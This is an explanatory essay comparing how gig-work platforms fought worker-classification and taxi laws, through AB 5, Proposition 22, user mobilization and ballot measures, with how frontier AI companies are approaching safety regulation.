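# How technology firms reshape the rules meant to constrain them: from gig-work platforms to frontier AI companies

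## What is being regulated, and how firms influence rules

Uber, Lyft and DoorDash are platform firms, which match customers with workers through a phone app and keep part of what the customer pays. From about 2012 to 2026, they fought laws that would have made those workers their employees, using legislatures, courts, elections and ballot measures. Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. They now face safety regulation and have tried to shape it. Although the two industries sell very different things, both grew faster than the law adapted, and both face rules that affect how they run their business.

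### What employment status is worth

Worker classification is the legal decision whether a worker is an employee or an independent contractor. Most workplace protections in American law apply only to employees. In California, employees have a right to the minimum wage, overtime pay, meal and rest breaks, paid sick leave and reimbursement of job expenses. Their employers must also pay into unemployment insurance and carry workers' compensation, which covers injuries on the job. Contractors get almost none of this. According to the California Court of Appeal in *People v. Uber Technologies, Inc.* (2020), Uber and Lyft paid drivers nothing for time spent logged in without a passenger, and nothing toward gasoline, phone or repairs. The companies also provided no overtime premium, sick days or workers' compensation.

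Federal law governs the right to unionize. The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who organize and bargain collectively, but it excludes independent contractors, who may face antitrust suits if they jointly set prices. Federal authorities apply their own test of who counts as an employee under the act, so a state that reclassifies drivers as employees for pay purposes does not give them a federally protected right to unionize.

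Platform firms resist employment status mainly because it is expensive. In 2019 Barclays estimated, in figures published by Quartz, that employing a part-time driver who earned $15,600 a year would add $1,585 in payroll taxes and training, before workers' compensation. Barclays assumed 140,000 Uber drivers and 80,000 Lyft drivers in California, which gave totals of $222 million a year for Uber and $127 million for Lyft. Those headcounts look low, since the Court of Appeal gave more than 311,000 for Uber in 2019 and around 305,000 for Lyft. But many of the extra drivers worked very little, and payroll taxes mostly follow earnings, so doubling the headcount would not double the total. The $1,585 also excludes wages for waiting time and vehicle expenses, which would raise the estimate.

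In *What would Uber and Lyft owe to the State Unemployment Insurance Fund?*, Berkeley researchers Jacobs and Reich (2020) estimated that the two companies would have paid $413 million into California's fund from 2014 to 2019 had they treated drivers as employees. California charges a new employer 3.4 percent of the first $7,000 it pays each worker in a year. According to state data, 640,000 people drove for the two companies in 2018. Jacobs and Reich raised this count to 768,000 because about a fifth of platform drivers used more than one app and each company owes the tax separately. They estimated that 571,000 of these earned less than $7,000, averaging $3,500, and that the other 197,000 earned more. That made $3.38 billion of pay taxable in 2018, for a tax of $114.8 million.

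The 2018 figure is the more reliable of the two. Jacobs and Reich had no Californian data on growth, so they used the growth curve of King County, Washington, for the other years. They also applied the new-employer rate throughout, although an established employer's rate depends on its claims history. Still, a check against national tax records came within 1.3 percent of their result. The sum is large for the fund but modest per driver, about $150 in 2018, so unemployment insurance alone cannot explain how hard the companies fought.

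The companies stress flexibility. In the 2020 case, an expert for Uber testified that more than half of its drivers worked 12 hours a week or less, and an expert for Lyft testified that 91 percent of its drivers thought a flexible schedule important. California's legislators had anticipated this argument and wrote into their 2019 law that nothing in it was meant to reduce employees' freedom to work part-time, intermittently or for several employers. No statute obliges an employer to impose shifts. Drivers could still lose some flexibility, though, because a company that owes an hourly minimum to everyone who is logged in has a good reason to limit how many people log in.

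### The ABC test

California decides most classification disputes with the ABC test. The test presumes that a worker is an employee unless the hiring firm proves all of the following:

- **Part A:** the worker is free from the firm's control and direction, both under the contract and in fact.
- **Part B:** the work falls outside the usual course of the firm's business.
- **Part C:** the worker ordinarily runs an independent trade or business of their own, in the same line of work.

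If a firm fails any one part of the test, the worker is an employee. The California Labor and Workforce Development Agency's guidance page, *ABC Test*, gives examples. Under part A, home knitters who followed a company's patterns were under its control, regardless of when they worked. A shop that calls in a plumber to fix a leak satisfies part B, while a bakery that regularly hires cake decorators for its custom cakes does not. Under part C, the worker's independent business must already exist, and a firm cannot create one by writing "independent contractor" into the contract.

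The ABC test reached California through a case against Dynamex, a courier company. Dynamex treated its on-demand drivers as employees until 2004, when it relabelled them contractors to save money. The drivers used their own vehicles, set their own schedules and could turn down deliveries or work for a competitor, much as Uber's drivers later could. In April 2018 the California Supreme Court ruled unanimously, in *Dynamex Operations West v. Superior Court*, that the ABC test applied to such workers under the state's wage orders, which set rules on pay and hours for each industry. Dynamex had argued for an older standard, named *Borello* after a 1989 case, in which a court weighs several factors whose importance varies with the facts. A company with good lawyers can argue over those factors for a long time, whereas a court applying the ABC test can stop at the first part the company fails.

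The legislature put the ruling into statute with Assembly Bill 5 (AB 5), which the governor signed on September 18, 2019. The text, in the California Labor and Workforce Development Agency's *AB5 Statute* (2019), extended the test beyond the wage orders to the whole Labor Code and to unemployment insurance. It also let the state attorney general and certain city attorneys ask a court to order a company to stop misclassifying its workers. Many occupations went back to the *Borello* test, including doctors, lawyers, architects, insurance agents and, for a few years, commercial fishermen, but ride-hailing drivers did not.

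A driver in San Francisco might own her car, drive for Uber twelve hours a week and open the Lyft app when business is slow. The evidence on part A is mixed. She chooses her hours and route and may decline any ride, but Uber sets the base fare, may track her speed and braking, forbids her to take cash or street hails, and may remove her from the app if passengers rate her badly. Part C looks hard for Uber to meet because, although she has a car and uses two apps, she has no clientele of her own, doesn't advertise and can't freely set her prices.

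The Court of Appeal found that the companies would probably fail on part B, so it did not need to settle either point. Uber and Lyft argued that they ran a marketplace, like eBay, in which drivers and riders were both customers, and that drivers therefore performed no service for the companies. The court called this a false choice, because a driver's work can serve both the rider and the company. Both companies solicited riders, collected the fares and kept a share of each one. A federal judge had made the same point in 2015, writing that Uber sells rides as well as software.

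The ruling concerned a preliminary injunction, a temporary order before trial, so the court decided only that the state was likely to win. The court never made a final decision under AB 5 alone. Twelve days after the opinion, California voters passed Proposition 22, which changed the standard for app-based drivers, and the parties then agreed to dissolve the injunction, according to Justia's *In re Uber Technologies Wage and Hour Cases*.

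### What AI safety rules require

Safety rules for frontier AI companies are mostly procedural. Four duties recur, though not every law contains all of them. A company may have to publish a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangers it tests its models for, such as help with making biological weapons, and what safeguards it will apply when a test finds one. It may have to report serious incidents to a public authority within a fixed time. It may also have to let an outside auditor check whether it has followed its framework, and whistleblower protections may forbid it to punish employees who report dangers. Unlike a wage bill, the cost of writing a framework is trivial for a company that spends billions on computing, but the company stands to lose secrecy, time and some protection from lawsuits.

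### How industries influence the rules

Economists have long asked why a few companies so often prevail over a public that outnumbers them. The usual starting point is a 1971 article by the Chicago economist George Stigler, *The theory of economic regulation*. Stigler argued that an industry usually obtains its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit," while economists at the time tended to think that governments regulated industries for the public's benefit. Industries want subsidies, barriers against new competitors, restrictions on substitute products and help in fixing prices, and only the state can compel people to supply these.

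Stigler's explanation depends on who has enough at stake to act. Quotas on imported oil, he wrote, cost Americans $5 billion a year or more. In a country of some 200 million people, that was about $25 a head, too little for anyone to study oil policy or choose a senator over it. The refiners gained enough to justify a permanent political operation. A legislator who refused them would make a determined enemy and get little thanks from anyone else. According to ProMarket (2021), Stigler took from the economist Mancur Olson the idea that compact groups of producers organize more easily than scattered consumers. Producers can therefore win a policy that costs the public more in total than they gain from it. Stigler did think that voters would have rejected the oil quotas in a direct and informed vote.

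His evidence was suggestive at best. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to 7,000-pound loads if they served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the railroads, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks serving only one. Across the states, weight limits were looser where trucks posed less of a threat to railroads. His tests on occupational licensing gave weaker results, as he acknowledged.

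Stigler's theory also allows for industries to lose, since he expected an organized opponent with money and votes to delay or block what an industry wanted. Platform firms had such opponents. In the 2020 case, the Teamsters and the Service Employees International Union's California council filed briefs supporting the state, and the US Chamber of Commerce filed in support of the companies. AI safety rules protect almost everyone a little, or a great deal in a catastrophe, but no large group of people depends on them for wages, so by Stigler's logic they should be easier to defeat than wage laws.

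Later writers called this kind of outcome regulatory capture, a phrase Stigler's article never used (Carrigan and Coglianese, *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*). The label then spread to almost any rule that a company liked. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) defines capture more strictly: regulation, in law or in application, is consistently directed away from the public interest and toward the regulated industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself."

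Anyone who alleges capture must define the public interest in a way that evidence or argument could refute, show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry, and show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. A company's profit from a rule is weak evidence of capture, because the company may profit by accident or because the rule is a good one. Carpenter and Moss give the example of Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer who in 1892 advised a client to keep the new Interstate Commerce Commission because it would come to share the railroads' view. His letter shows only that someone with a stake in the outcome expected capture, though generations of scholars have quoted it as proof that capture occurred.

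They also distinguish strong capture, in which the public would be better off with no regulation or a wholly new regime, from weak capture, in which industry influence reduces a rule's benefits without eliminating them. They concede that their standard will miss some real cases because intent is hard to document. It is still the right standard for the fights over drivers and AI models, where lobbying is easy to find and the public interest is itself in dispute. An industry's organized effort to block, weaken, replace or repeal a rule is better called counter-mobilization, whether or not it ends in capture.

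Companies can also influence rules without persuading anyone. Political scientists distinguish instrumental power, which a company exercises through lobbying, donations and campaigns, from structural power, which it has because a government depends on its investment, jobs or services. Officials may hold back from a rule simply because they fear the company will leave. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) describes this dependence as mutual and varying from firm to firm. Hungary's government, for example, courted German carmakers, whose factories its growth relied on, but imposed punishing taxes on foreign banks.

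Uber and Lyft tried this kind of pressure in August 2020. When a judge ordered them to stop classifying drivers as contractors, they announced that they would leave California, according to the law firm Clark Hill's *Uber and Lyft to Stay in California … for Now* (2020). The Court of Appeal suspended the order while it heard the case, and service continued. It is impossible to tell how far the threat influenced the judges, but they did not simply give way. As a condition of the delay, they required each chief executive to swear that the company had a plan to comply within 30 days if it lost both the appeal and the November vote. A threat to withdraw is less effective when a company has to show that it has such a plan.

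Both kinds of power depend on how much attention the public pays. Culpepper (2010) studied the rules on corporate takeovers in Europe and Japan and concluded that "business power goes down as political salience goes up," where salience means how much the public cares about an issue. When salience is low, which Culpepper calls quiet politics, officials defer to industry's expertise and settle the details with its representatives in committees that get little press coverage. In noisy politics, when voters are paying attention, politicians have something to lose by siding with business.

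Business does not always lose when an issue attracts public attention. Swiss companies were united against popular initiatives on immigration and executive pay, and lost both. They were equally united against an inheritance tax, and won after persuading the press and voters that it would put small and medium-sized firms out of business. By 2021 Culpepper was also stressing that individual companies, especially technology giants, had begun to eclipse the business associations that used to speak for them. Such a company can campaign publicly in its own name, and a platform firm can also reach voters through the app already on their phones.

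## Operating first and enlisting customers

Many cities let only licensed taxis sell rides, limited the number of licenses and set the fares. Uber began selling rides without waiting for cities to change these laws, signed up drivers and passengers as fast as it could, and turned to them for help when officials objected. The law professors Barry and Pollman (2016) named this approach in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*. They define a regulatory entrepreneur as one who takes up a line of business that needs the law to change, and plans from the outset to change it. Most corporate lobbying instead defends a business that is already legal, as American carmakers have long done in fighting fuel-efficiency rules.

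The definition applies to a line of business, not a whole company. Google's self-driving cars, for example, could not become a viable business until states allowed them on their roads, even though its search engine was plainly legal. A company can also get what it needs without a change to the written law if a regulator credibly promises not to enforce a rule.

### Entering without permission

Uber and Lyft rarely conceded that they were breaking taxi law. They said it did not apply to them because they were technology companies and the officials who wrote the rules could not have had a smartphone app in mind. Barry and Pollman think that a motivated company can often manufacture a legal gray area in this way, and that at first it cares little whether its reading of the law is correct. Uber reportedly ignored a cease-and-desist demand in San Francisco, its first city. It paid its drivers'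 fines in Paris. New York State's attorney general complained in a 2014 court filing that Lyft had "simply waltzed into New York" although three agencies had told it to stop.

Fines did little to slow Uber and Lyft. The philosopher Hughes writes in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship, Fair Competition, and Obeying the Law* that they paid about $4 million in fines in Miami-Dade County as a cost of doing business. In Philadelphia, Lyft and UberX, Uber's cheaper service with drivers in their own cars, kept running in violation of an injunction. Both places eventually legalized the services. But Dutch regulators continued to oppose UberPop, which used drivers without taxi licenses, and Uber shut it down.

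In private, some Uber executives thought the company was operating illegally, not in a gray area. The Uber Files are more than 124,000 internal documents from 2013 to 2017 that Mark MacGann, a former senior Uber lobbyist, leaked to the *Guardian*. The newspaper and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists began reporting on them in July 2022. In a 2014 message, Uber's head of global communications told a colleague that the company sometimes had problems because it was simply illegal. During raids by the authorities in several countries, staff used a "kill switch" that cut an office's computers off from company data. In early 2016, when taxi drivers in Paris were attacking Uber cars, chief executive Travis Kalanick pressed for a counter-protest by Uber's drivers and dismissed colleagues' warnings about the danger, writing that violence would guarantee success. Kalanick's spokesperson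 denied that he had ever wanted to exploit violence at drivers' expense. MacGann had worked on Europe, the Middle East and Africa, so the leak is better evidence of what executives thought there than of how they ran their American campaigns.

### Growing too big to ban

Officials need time to notice a new service, argue about it, draft a rule and enforce it. A company that grows quickly in the meantime has many customers who support it when the rule arrives. Uber paid for some of its growth by subsidizing fares. Barry and Pollman report that it cut fares by 25 percent in San Francisco and Los Angeles and made up the difference to drivers. Companies seldom sell their main product at a loss, but the subsidy also brought Uber passengers who would complain to elected officials if the service disappeared.

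Uber used those passengers to pressure regulators in Virginia. When the state's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Uber to stop operating, the company sent its Virginia users the contact details of the official responsible, who spent a weekend answering hundreds of angry emails. Uber also hired a team of lobbyists. Within 48 hours, the state's transportation secretary told the department to leave the drivers alone, and several weeks later the state granted a temporary permit that Uber's lobbyists had proposed.

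This gets around the difficulty Stigler saw for scattered consumers. A passenger who would never study taxi policy may still tap a button, especially if the company has already written the message and looked up where to send it.

### New York, 2015

New York City was the country's largest taxi market and one of its most tightly regulated. In the summer of 2015 Mayor Bill de Blasio wanted to cap the growth of for-hire vehicles such as Uber's. Uber offered free rides to passengers willing to attend a protest at City Hall, and T-shirts and sandwiches to passers-by who joined in. It also used its app to urge drivers and passengers to write to the city, which received more than 20,000 emails in five days.

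In mid-July Uber added a "de Blasio" button to its app, supposedly to show what the service would be like under the mayor's plan. Users who pressed it consistently saw a 25-minute wait, followed by a link to a petition. Uber also ran television advertisements in which drivers described how they had struggled to find work or pay their mortgages before Uber. It argued in the advertisements that the mayor, who had taken large donations from the taxi industry, should not put "taxi donors ahead of jobs."

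The city dropped the plan on July 22, within a week of the button's appearance. The button, the advertisements and the lobbying all began at about the same time, so nobody can say how much the app contributed. Twenty thousand emails is a lot for officials to receive about vehicle licensing, even if it is small relative to the city's population of more than eight million. The city did adopt a cap three years later, in 2018.

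Such a campaign may also be a poor guide to what users think. In *Teen Safety, Uber's Protests, and the Democratic Process*, a hostile account, Edelman describes the New York effort as astroturf, a corporate campaign made to look like a popular one, because Uber gave users incomplete information designed to provoke an immediate reaction. He also recalls that in 2015 Uber delivered eight boxes to regulators in St. Louis that supposedly held petitions but contained only water bottles. The New Yorkers' emails were real, but the people who sent them had seen only one figure, and it came from Uber, which had the most to lose.

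### Where the method works

Barry and Pollman argue that only some businesses can use this strategy. The business must be able to add users cheaply, as a software company can but an advertising agency can't. It needs frequent contact with its users, preferably through a channel that records where they live, so that it can direct each user's complaint to that user's own representative. Its users should include both rich and poor people, because American policy tends to follow high earners' preferences, while poorer people have more sympathetic stories.

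Whether a company can operate first depends as much on the law it would break as on its business. A company can budget for fines, but the threat of prison makes executives careful. Some states treat running an unlicensed money-transfer business as a felony, and mobile payment companies have been less bold than Uber. State and local rules are easier to challenge than national ones, since politics costs less there and a company can choose where to fight. When Portland, Oregon, resisted, Uber opened across the river in Vancouver, Washington, and then in the suburbs, until Portland's mayor said it had "surrounded us."

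Courts are much less promising. Napster, which let people swap music files, gained users from the publicity when the record industry sued it, then lost the case and went bankrupt. Aereo, which streamed broadcast television, lost at the Supreme Court and also went bankrupt. Both were fighting federal copyright law in federal courts, where judges serve for life. Kang adds in *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* that a private competitor with the right to sue has no reason to care how popular the defendant is. A company can still win, as the makers of videocassette recorders did in their own copyright case at the Supreme Court, but its users will be of little help.

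### How often it succeeded

Barry and Pollman chose prominent companies to illustrate a theory, which leaves open how typical those companies' successes were. Tzur (2019), in *Uber Über regulation?*, avoided selecting only famous disputes by comparing the responses of the 40 largest American cities. Regulators approved the ride-hailing companies in 31 of the 40 (77.5 percent) and rarely pursued harsh enforcement, even where the companies operated illegally. Established interests, most obviously the taxi trade, limited acceptance only somewhat. Tzur's explanation is that the companies did the organizing that consumers could not do for themselves, and profited from it. The number of approvals fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, because officials might have approved a popular service without any campaign. The companies also had the most users to call on in large cities.

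According to the R Street Institute (2018), a free-market think tank that graded cities' rules, the companies faced existential questions about insurance and background checks at the start of 2014 and had largely settled them less than two years later. In March 2015, Uber and Lyft agreed with insurers on a model for insurance rules.

Collier, Dubal and Carter (2018), in *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption*, studied Uber's conflicts in cities, state legislatures and courts. They found that after Uber successfully disregarded the old rules, lawmakers wrote new ones for it and left the old ones in place for taxis, rather than deregulating the trade. Ride-hailing companies usually sought these laws from state legislatures, which could override hostile cities. Collier, Dubal and Carter call the result "challenger capture" because Uber largely prevailed. Carpenter and Moss define capture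 more strictly, and under their definition one would also have to show that the new rules served the public worse.

They also describe Uber as a surrogate representative. Customers and drivers were numerous but had no organization strong enough to act alone, so Uber spoke for them when their interests matched its own. *Labor Platforms and Gig Work*, an earlier working paper by Collier, Dubal and Carter (2017), notes that Uber mobilized drivers, but not on labor issues. Unions, newer worker groups and plaintiffs' lawyers took up those issues, each with interests of their own. A driver who wrote to City Hall in 2015 helped keep the app running but gained no wage protection. In 2020 the companies again used in-app messages, now to campaign for Proposition 22, which kept drivers classified as independent contractors.

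*By the People and for the People* (Wen, Walker and Yue, 2025) is the best test of whether mobilizing customers works. The study followed the American states from 2012 to 2019 and recorded the years in which ride-hailing companies asked users to sign petitions to a state government. Uber was behind every such campaign. The researchers then looked at whether the state legalized the industry and how many of four passenger-protection rules it adopted. The companies opposed all four rules: insurance above the level agreed with insurers in 2015, fingerprinting of drivers, commercial licenses, and yearly third-party vehicle inspections.

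| | User mobilization | Lobbying (one standard deviation more) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of legalization | more than four times as high | almost 50 percent higher |
| Strictness of passenger-protection rules | more than 75 percent higher | 20 percent lower |

No state adopted more than three of the four rules, so a 75 percent increase probably means about one extra rule at most. Companies also do not choose states at random, and may have mobilized users where they already faced trouble. Wen and colleagues tried to correct for this by using Airbnb hosts' protests to predict where Uber would run campaigns. They reasoned that both companies faced similar opposition but dealt with different bills. They concede that the two industries' fortunes may be linked, and they make no causal claim.

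Their evidence on how a campaign might backfire is still suggestive. Mobilization was associated with stricter rules only where users could edit the message to lawmakers, which suggests that some users asked for things Uber had not intended. The association was also stronger where the press was discussing passenger safety. It held for rules passed after legalization too, so it does not look like a simple bargain in which companies accepted tougher rules in exchange for legal status. Uber's campaigns peaked in 2015 and then fell sharply, while the number of lobbyists it hired kept growing. Wen and colleagues suspect that the company had learned from experience, though by then most of the fights over legalization were also ending.

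### Whether the public gained

Not all of the taxi rules that Uber ignored were good. Limits on the number of cabs protected existing license owners, and license prices fell steeply once Uber and Lyft arrived, which suggests how much that protection had been worth. Passengers in New York's outer boroughs, where cabs were hard to find, could now get a ride. Kang argues that such rules had escaped democratic review for years, and that companies that defied them forced governments to decide in public whether to keep them, but does not think the companies always deserved to win. Electric-scooter companies tried a similar strategy with less success.

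Hughes objects that a business cannot fairly ask others to respect its property while it ignores the laws that define their property. Taxi owners had a legal right to face only competitors who followed the rules, and Uber took that right away without waiting for the legislature. Hughes would excuse breaking a transparently unjust law, such as one requiring racial segregation, but not a rule that reasonable people defend and that a company can try to change through politics. He applies this view even to Philadelphia, though he thinks its taxi rules raised serious concerns about justice.

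Kang's argument is persuasive on limits to the number of cabs, which mainly served cab owners. It is weaker on insurance and background checks, which protected passengers. It also treats the public's reaction as a kind of referendum, but in New York Uber framed the choice put to the public.

### What AI companies have repeated

Frontier AI companies have also grown quickly. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and reported 400 million weekly users in February 2025. The European Union's first duties for general-purpose AI models took effect that August, and California's governor signed a safety law for frontier developers in September. Lawmakers in both places were regulating products that many of their voters already used.

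AI companies have had less occasion to defy safety rules because few existed. Nothing like the taxi medallion system restricted them from selling to customers. They need legislators to refrain from passing an expensive safety law, not to repeal an existing one, so OpenAI's position is closer to the carmakers' than to Uber's. Copyright offers a closer parallel to Uber, since developers trained models on books and articles without asking the owners and argued that the law allowed it. But their opponents in those disputes are mostly private plaintiffs in federal court, as Napster's were.

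One regulator did try to stop a popular AI product early. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, added privacy notices and an age check, and restored the service about four weeks later. Uber, by contrast, had kept operating in San Francisco. The Italian case is a single example and concerned privacy, where European fines can reach 4 percent of a company's worldwide revenue, so OpenAI's compliance may reflect heavier penalties more than a different attitude to the law.

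There is no good public evidence that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta has used a chatbot to mobilize its users against a safety bill. This is some evidence that none has, because an in-app campaign works only if huge numbers of people see it, whereas a private meeting leaves little trace. The companies do have the means to run such a campaign, since they can add users cheaply, hear from them often and know a good deal about them. In 2012, as Wen and colleagues recount, Google directed its users to email their representatives about two federal bills on online piracy.

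AI companies lack a comparable grievance to offer their users. Requiring a developer to publish a safety framework or report incidents to a state agency changes nothing on the user's screen, so there is no equivalent of the 25-minute wait that Uber displayed. AI safety rules also resemble fingerprinting and vehicle inspections, which protect the public at the company's expense. For rules of that kind, Uber's campaigns were associated with stricter outcomes and its lobbying with looser ones. An executive who took those results seriously would hire more lobbyists rather than mobilize users. Mobilizing users would make more sense if a bill threatened to take a popular model off the market or bar teenagers from chatbots, since users would then have something to lose.

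## Ballot measures

About half of the American states let citizens draft a law, collect signatures for it and put it to a statewide vote. A law that voters adopt this way is called an initiative statute, and a company can sponsor one. The procedure suits a platform firm that has lost in the legislature, because its passengers and drivers are also voters, and they can only accept or reject the text the firm has written. By contrast, when Uber let users edit its messages to lawmakers, some apparently asked for stricter safety rules.

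### Proposition 22

Uber, Lyft and DoorDash first threatened a ballot measure in August 2019, while AB 5 was still before California's legislature. They pledged $90 million, hoping to win an exemption from the bill, but did not get one. In the last days of October, each of them deposited $30 million in a campaign committee, according to the California Secretary of State's *Proposition 022*, and two other delivery companies, Instacart and Postmates, added $10 million each. Collecting the signatures took little of this money, nearly $6.5 million according to *Proposition 22* (Urban and Zaechelein, 2020). The measure qualified in May 2020 for that November's ballot.

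Proposition 22 made app-based drivers independent contractors, provided that the company let them choose their hours, turn down any request and work for competitors. In return, it gave them some benefits that contractors normally lack: a pay guarantee, insurance against accidents on the job, and a health insurance subsidy. Drivers qualified for the subsidy if they averaged at least 15 hours of driving a week, and for the full amount at 25 hours. They still had no sick pay, family leave, unemployment insurance or pay for time spent waiting between rides.

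By election day the companies had put in about $205 million, Courthouse News reported, while unions and other opponents had raised $20.3 million. No ballot measure in California had ever cost so much. Uber gave $58.4 million and Lyft $48.9 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Billions have been spent on California's ballot measure battles* (2020). Barclays estimated in 2019 that employing drivers would cost the two companies hundreds of millions of dollars a year. At that rate, a win would repay their contributions within months.

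The campaign presented the measure as good for drivers, many of whom were people of color. KQED's *Prop. 22 Explained* describes mailers that looked like progressive voter guides and came from groups that did not exist, among them "Feel the Bern, Progressive Voter Guide." That name used the slogan of Bernie Sanders, who opposed the measure. The head of the California NAACP, a civil rights organization, endorsed it while the campaign was paying her consulting firm $85,000. Advertisements cited a survey in which four out of five drivers preferred to be contractors, but the survey was an informal poll on a blog that could not check whether respondents were drivers.

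The companies also campaigned through their apps and delivery bags. Uber sent passengers notifications urging them to vote early and "help keep Uber in your city." DoorDash supplied restaurants with bags that carried the campaign's message, and said restaurants had requested more than four million. Hector Castellanos, a full-time Uber driver who opposed the measure, repeatedly had to press either "Yes on Prop. 22" or "OK" in the app before he could continue working. Uber replied that drivers should see the message only once, when signing off, and changed it so they could close it without answering. Castellanos and another driver sued, but a judge refused to halt the messages and called the request "repugnant to free speech rights."

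In late October, a poll of likely voters found 46 percent in favor, 42 percent opposed and 12 percent undecided. The measure then passed with 58.4 percent in the first count and slightly more in the final one. This result is consistent with nearly all the undecided voters choosing yes, although polls have a margin of error and some people may have switched sides. Shares in Uber and Lyft rose by 11 to 13 percent before the market opened the next morning (Melley, 2020, *Uber, Lyft spend big, win in California vote about drivers*).

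It is hard to say how many of those votes the spending won. The Los Angeles Times ranked the ten most expensive ballot fights in California over about two decades, and the better-funded side won nine of them. The exception was a 2016 cigarette tax, which passed despite the tobacco companies' spending. In most of the ten, though, companies were spending to defeat a proposal, which is easier because unsure voters can keep the law as it is. Apart from a set of agreements on tribal casinos, Proposition 22 is the only case on the list of an industry paying to pass a law about itself. Donors also give more when a campaign looks winnable. And Uber and Lyft had already lost a 2016 vote on driver background checks in Austin, Texas, despite their spending.

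### What the pay guarantee is worth

The best-known promise in Proposition 22 was a pay floor of 120 percent of the minimum wage plus 30 cents a mile. Both parts apply only to engaged time, which begins when a driver accepts a request and ends when she completes it. If her earnings over a pay period fall short of the floor, the company pays her the difference.

Suppose a driver logs in for an hour, spends 20 minutes of it waiting, and drives 16 miles, 12 of them during engaged time. The minimum wage for large employers was $13 in 2020, so her floor is 120% of that, or $15.60, per engaged hour. As an employee, she would get at least $13 for the whole hour if the law counts her waiting as work, and her employer would have to reimburse the cost of all 16 miles. The cost per mile is disputed, so the table uses both the measure's 30 cents and the federal tax authorities' 2020 rate of 57.5 cents,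 which allows for the car's loss of value.

| | Proposition 22 floor | Employee on minimum wage |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for time | $10.40 (40 minutes at $15.60 an hour) | $13.00 (60 minutes at $13.00 an hour) |
| Payment for the car | $3.60 (12 miles at 30 cents) | Full cost of 16 miles |
| Left if a mile costs 30 cents | $9.20 | $13.00 |
| Left if a mile costs 57.5 cents | $4.80 | $13.00 |

The extra 20 percent makes up for unpaid waiting only if the driver waits for less than a sixth of her time. When she waits for a third of it, 120 percent of the minimum wage becomes 80 percent.

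Before the vote, UC Berkeley's Labor Center estimated that the guarantee would leave a driver with a minimum of $5.64 an hour after waiting time and wear on the car, KQED reported. Uber and Lyft disputed this and commissioned a study that estimated what drivers would make, rather than the minimum, at $25 to $27 an hour. If the companies' figure was right, fares would nearly always have exceeded the minimum, and the guarantee would have cost the companies almost nothing. Berkeley's figure matters most to drivers in a bad week, or if the companies later cut fares.

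### Putting the law out of the legislature's reach

California's constitution forbids the legislature to amend an initiative statute without another public vote, unless the initiative permits it. Proposition 22 allowed amendments, but only by a seven-eighths vote of each house, or 35 of 40 senators and 70 of 80 Assembly members, compared with 27 and 54 to override a governor's veto. Six senators could therefore block any change to drivers' benefits, and even a seven-eighths vote could not make the drivers employees. The measure also barred cities and counties from requiring further benefits.

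KQED called the threshold for amending Proposition 22 unprecedented. Its practical purpose was to make it harder for a later legislature to add more benefits and describe them as serving the measure's declared aim of giving drivers new protections.

Castellanos became the lead plaintiff in a constitutional challenge, joined by other drivers and the Service Employees International Union. The plaintiffs argued that because California's constitution gives the legislature "plenary power" over workers' compensation, voters could not remove a group of workers from that system by initiative. A trial judge agreed in 2021 and held the whole measure invalid. The Court of Appeal reversed most of that ruling in 2023, and in July 2024 the California Supreme Court unanimously upheld the measure in *Castellanos v. State of California*. It reasoned that voters share lawmaking power through the initiative,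 and that the constitution did not take that power away from them by granting power to the legislature. Urban and Zaechelein had noted before the election that nothing barred an initiative from dealing with workers' compensation.

The companies lost part of their protection. Proposition 22 had defined any law letting an organization bargain for drivers as an amendment, which would require a seven-eighths vote. The Court of Appeal struck down this provision because an initiative's sponsors cannot decide which future laws count as amending it. In 2025 the legislature passed a law by ordinary majority vote giving ride-hailing drivers the right to bargain collectively. The Supreme Court also left open whether the legislature could grant drivers workers' compensation by ordinary law.

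### Massachusetts

The companies tried to repeat their victory by drafting a similar measure for the November 2022 ballot in Massachusetts, where Attorney General Maura Healey had sued Uber and Lyft in July 2020 for misclassifying drivers. Healey certified that the measure met the constitutional requirements, even though her office was suing two of its sponsors. Opponents challenged her decision in court.

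Massachusetts requires all the parts of an initiative to be related or mutually dependent. In June 2022 the state's highest court, the Supreme Judicial Court, ruled unanimously in *El Koussa v. Attorney General* that the gig companies' initiative failed this test, which kept it off the ballot. Most of the initiative concerned the terms between companies and drivers, but vaguely worded provisions also appeared to limit the companies' liability to passengers, pedestrians or others injured by drivers. A voter might favor flexible work for drivers and still want to be able to sue Uber after a crash, but could not express both views in a single yes-or-no vote.

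The companies proposed new versions of their ballot measure for 2024. By then Healey had become governor, and her successor as attorney general, Andrea Campbell, had taken the misclassification case to trial. On June 27, 2024, the Supreme Judicial Court allowed the new versions to proceed. The same day, Campbell announced a settlement requiring Uber to pay $148 million and Lyft $27 million, mostly to current and former drivers. The companies also agreed to pay drivers at least $32.50 per hour of engaged time, provide paid sick leave and accident insurance, and drop their ballot measure. The settlement did not resolve whether drivers were employees.

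For the driver who spends a third of her hour waiting, the Massachusetts floor comes to $21.67. Proposition 22 would have given her $12.80 plus about $4 for mileage in the same year, when California's minimum wage had risen to $16. Some of the gap may reflect local fares and costs, but the two states also bargained from different positions. In California, the companies had written the terms and won voters' approval for them. In Massachusetts, they faced a trial they could lose, and the state faced a ballot measure that might overturn its case.

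Unions then used the ballot too. In November 2024, about 54 percent of Massachusetts voters approved Question 3, which lets ride-hailing drivers form unions and bargain with the companies while remaining contractors. An organization needs signatures from 25 percent of active drivers to represent all of them. State officials supervise the bargaining and approve any agreement. This oversight is meant to protect drivers from antitrust suits.

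### What limits the method

Single-subject rules, like the one in Massachusetts, prevent a company from attaching an unpopular provision to a popular one, but their effect depends on how strictly judges read them. California has such a rule, but its courts require only that the parts of a measure reasonably relate to a common purpose, and the Court of Appeal found that Proposition 22 met that standard. A sponsor that loses a single-subject challenge can redraft the measure and try again, as the companies did in Massachusetts, though this delays the measure by an election cycle.

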